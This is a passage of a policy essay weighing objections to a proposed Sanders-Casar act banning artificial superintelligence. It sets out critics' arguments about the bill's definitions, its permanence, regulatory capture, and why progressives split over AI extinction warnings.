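In Reason, Del Schlangen argued that the bill would make today's AI illegal. One of the bill's six precursor traits is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors said in their September press release that existing models can already do both. The ban would apply to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys such a system, and the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

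The definition of superintelligence could have the same effect. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as AGI. A prosecutor could quote him to argue that Astra matches human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Sanders and Casar might answer that dangerous systems should be illegal even if companies already sell them. That position would be consistent in itself, but it is hard to reconcile with Casar's assurance that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and would leave room for medical breakthroughs. A hospital using a frontier model for research might possess a banned system without knowing it. Clearer definitions and an exemption for ordinary users would fix part of the problem.

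Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised exaggerated claims about language models, objects mainly to the ban's permanence. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) accepts that a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary and supports a federal AI agency, but he rejects a permanent ban that the United States imposes on its own. Casar has heard similar complaints about the pause, including from people in the industry who don't want one without an international agreement. Sanders compares the problem to nuclear arms control and points out that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev.

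Charters also raise the common worry that licensing favours large companies. A pause could even preserve the leaders' position by stopping competitors from catching up. But this objection conflicts with Schlangen's. If the bill outlaws the best existing models, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose their main products. The bill could strengthen them only if regulators read the ban narrowly and let those products stay on sale.

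### What divides the two camps

Sanders and Bender both distrust AI companies, so distrust can't explain why only Sanders accepts the warnings. A person can coherently believe both that AI might kill everyone and that its makers are reckless, greedy or dishonest.

Beliefs about AI's abilities explain more of the split. People who think a language model is elaborate autocomplete see a ban on superintelligence as a ban on something imaginary. In their view, the law might do no direct harm, but it would frighten people and waste the legislature's time. People who think AI agents may soon run large projects without supervision consider the same law overdue. Evidence can change people's minds on this question, and in 2026 it weakened the case for the autocomplete view.

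The camps also disagree about who gains from alarm over AI. On 1 October, a week after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, Gebru told Goodman that AI companies were attempting "a ploy for regulatory capture". Companies with that aim would gain little from a bill that bans what several of them are trying to build. They would probably prefer the Stop Rogue AI Act, which two other members of Congress introduced on the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan. According to Common Dreams, that act would produce only voluntary guidelines for using AI agents.

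Some people in the industry support the ban, but the two Cappelletti names are an OpenAI researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, not executives. Critics can fairly reply that a bill with almost no chance of passing does the companies no harm and keeps superintelligence in the news. Casar's narrower bill might pass, so the companies' lobbying on it would be a better test of whether they want alarm to lead to binding limits.

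Progressives' choice of allies depends partly on whether they believe the extinction warnings. Someone who expects a catastrophe may put up with Bannon for a few extra votes, while someone who thinks the catastrophe is invented sees only harm in helping him. Bender and Hanna were still worried after the election. *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), a November episode of their podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, says that voters had rejected AI boosters and data centres, but that top Democrats were responding by moving closer to the technology industry and "AI safety" grifters. Existential-risk groups could reduce that suspicion by campaigning for limits on data centres or for workers' rights, which critics could support without changing their minds about extinction.
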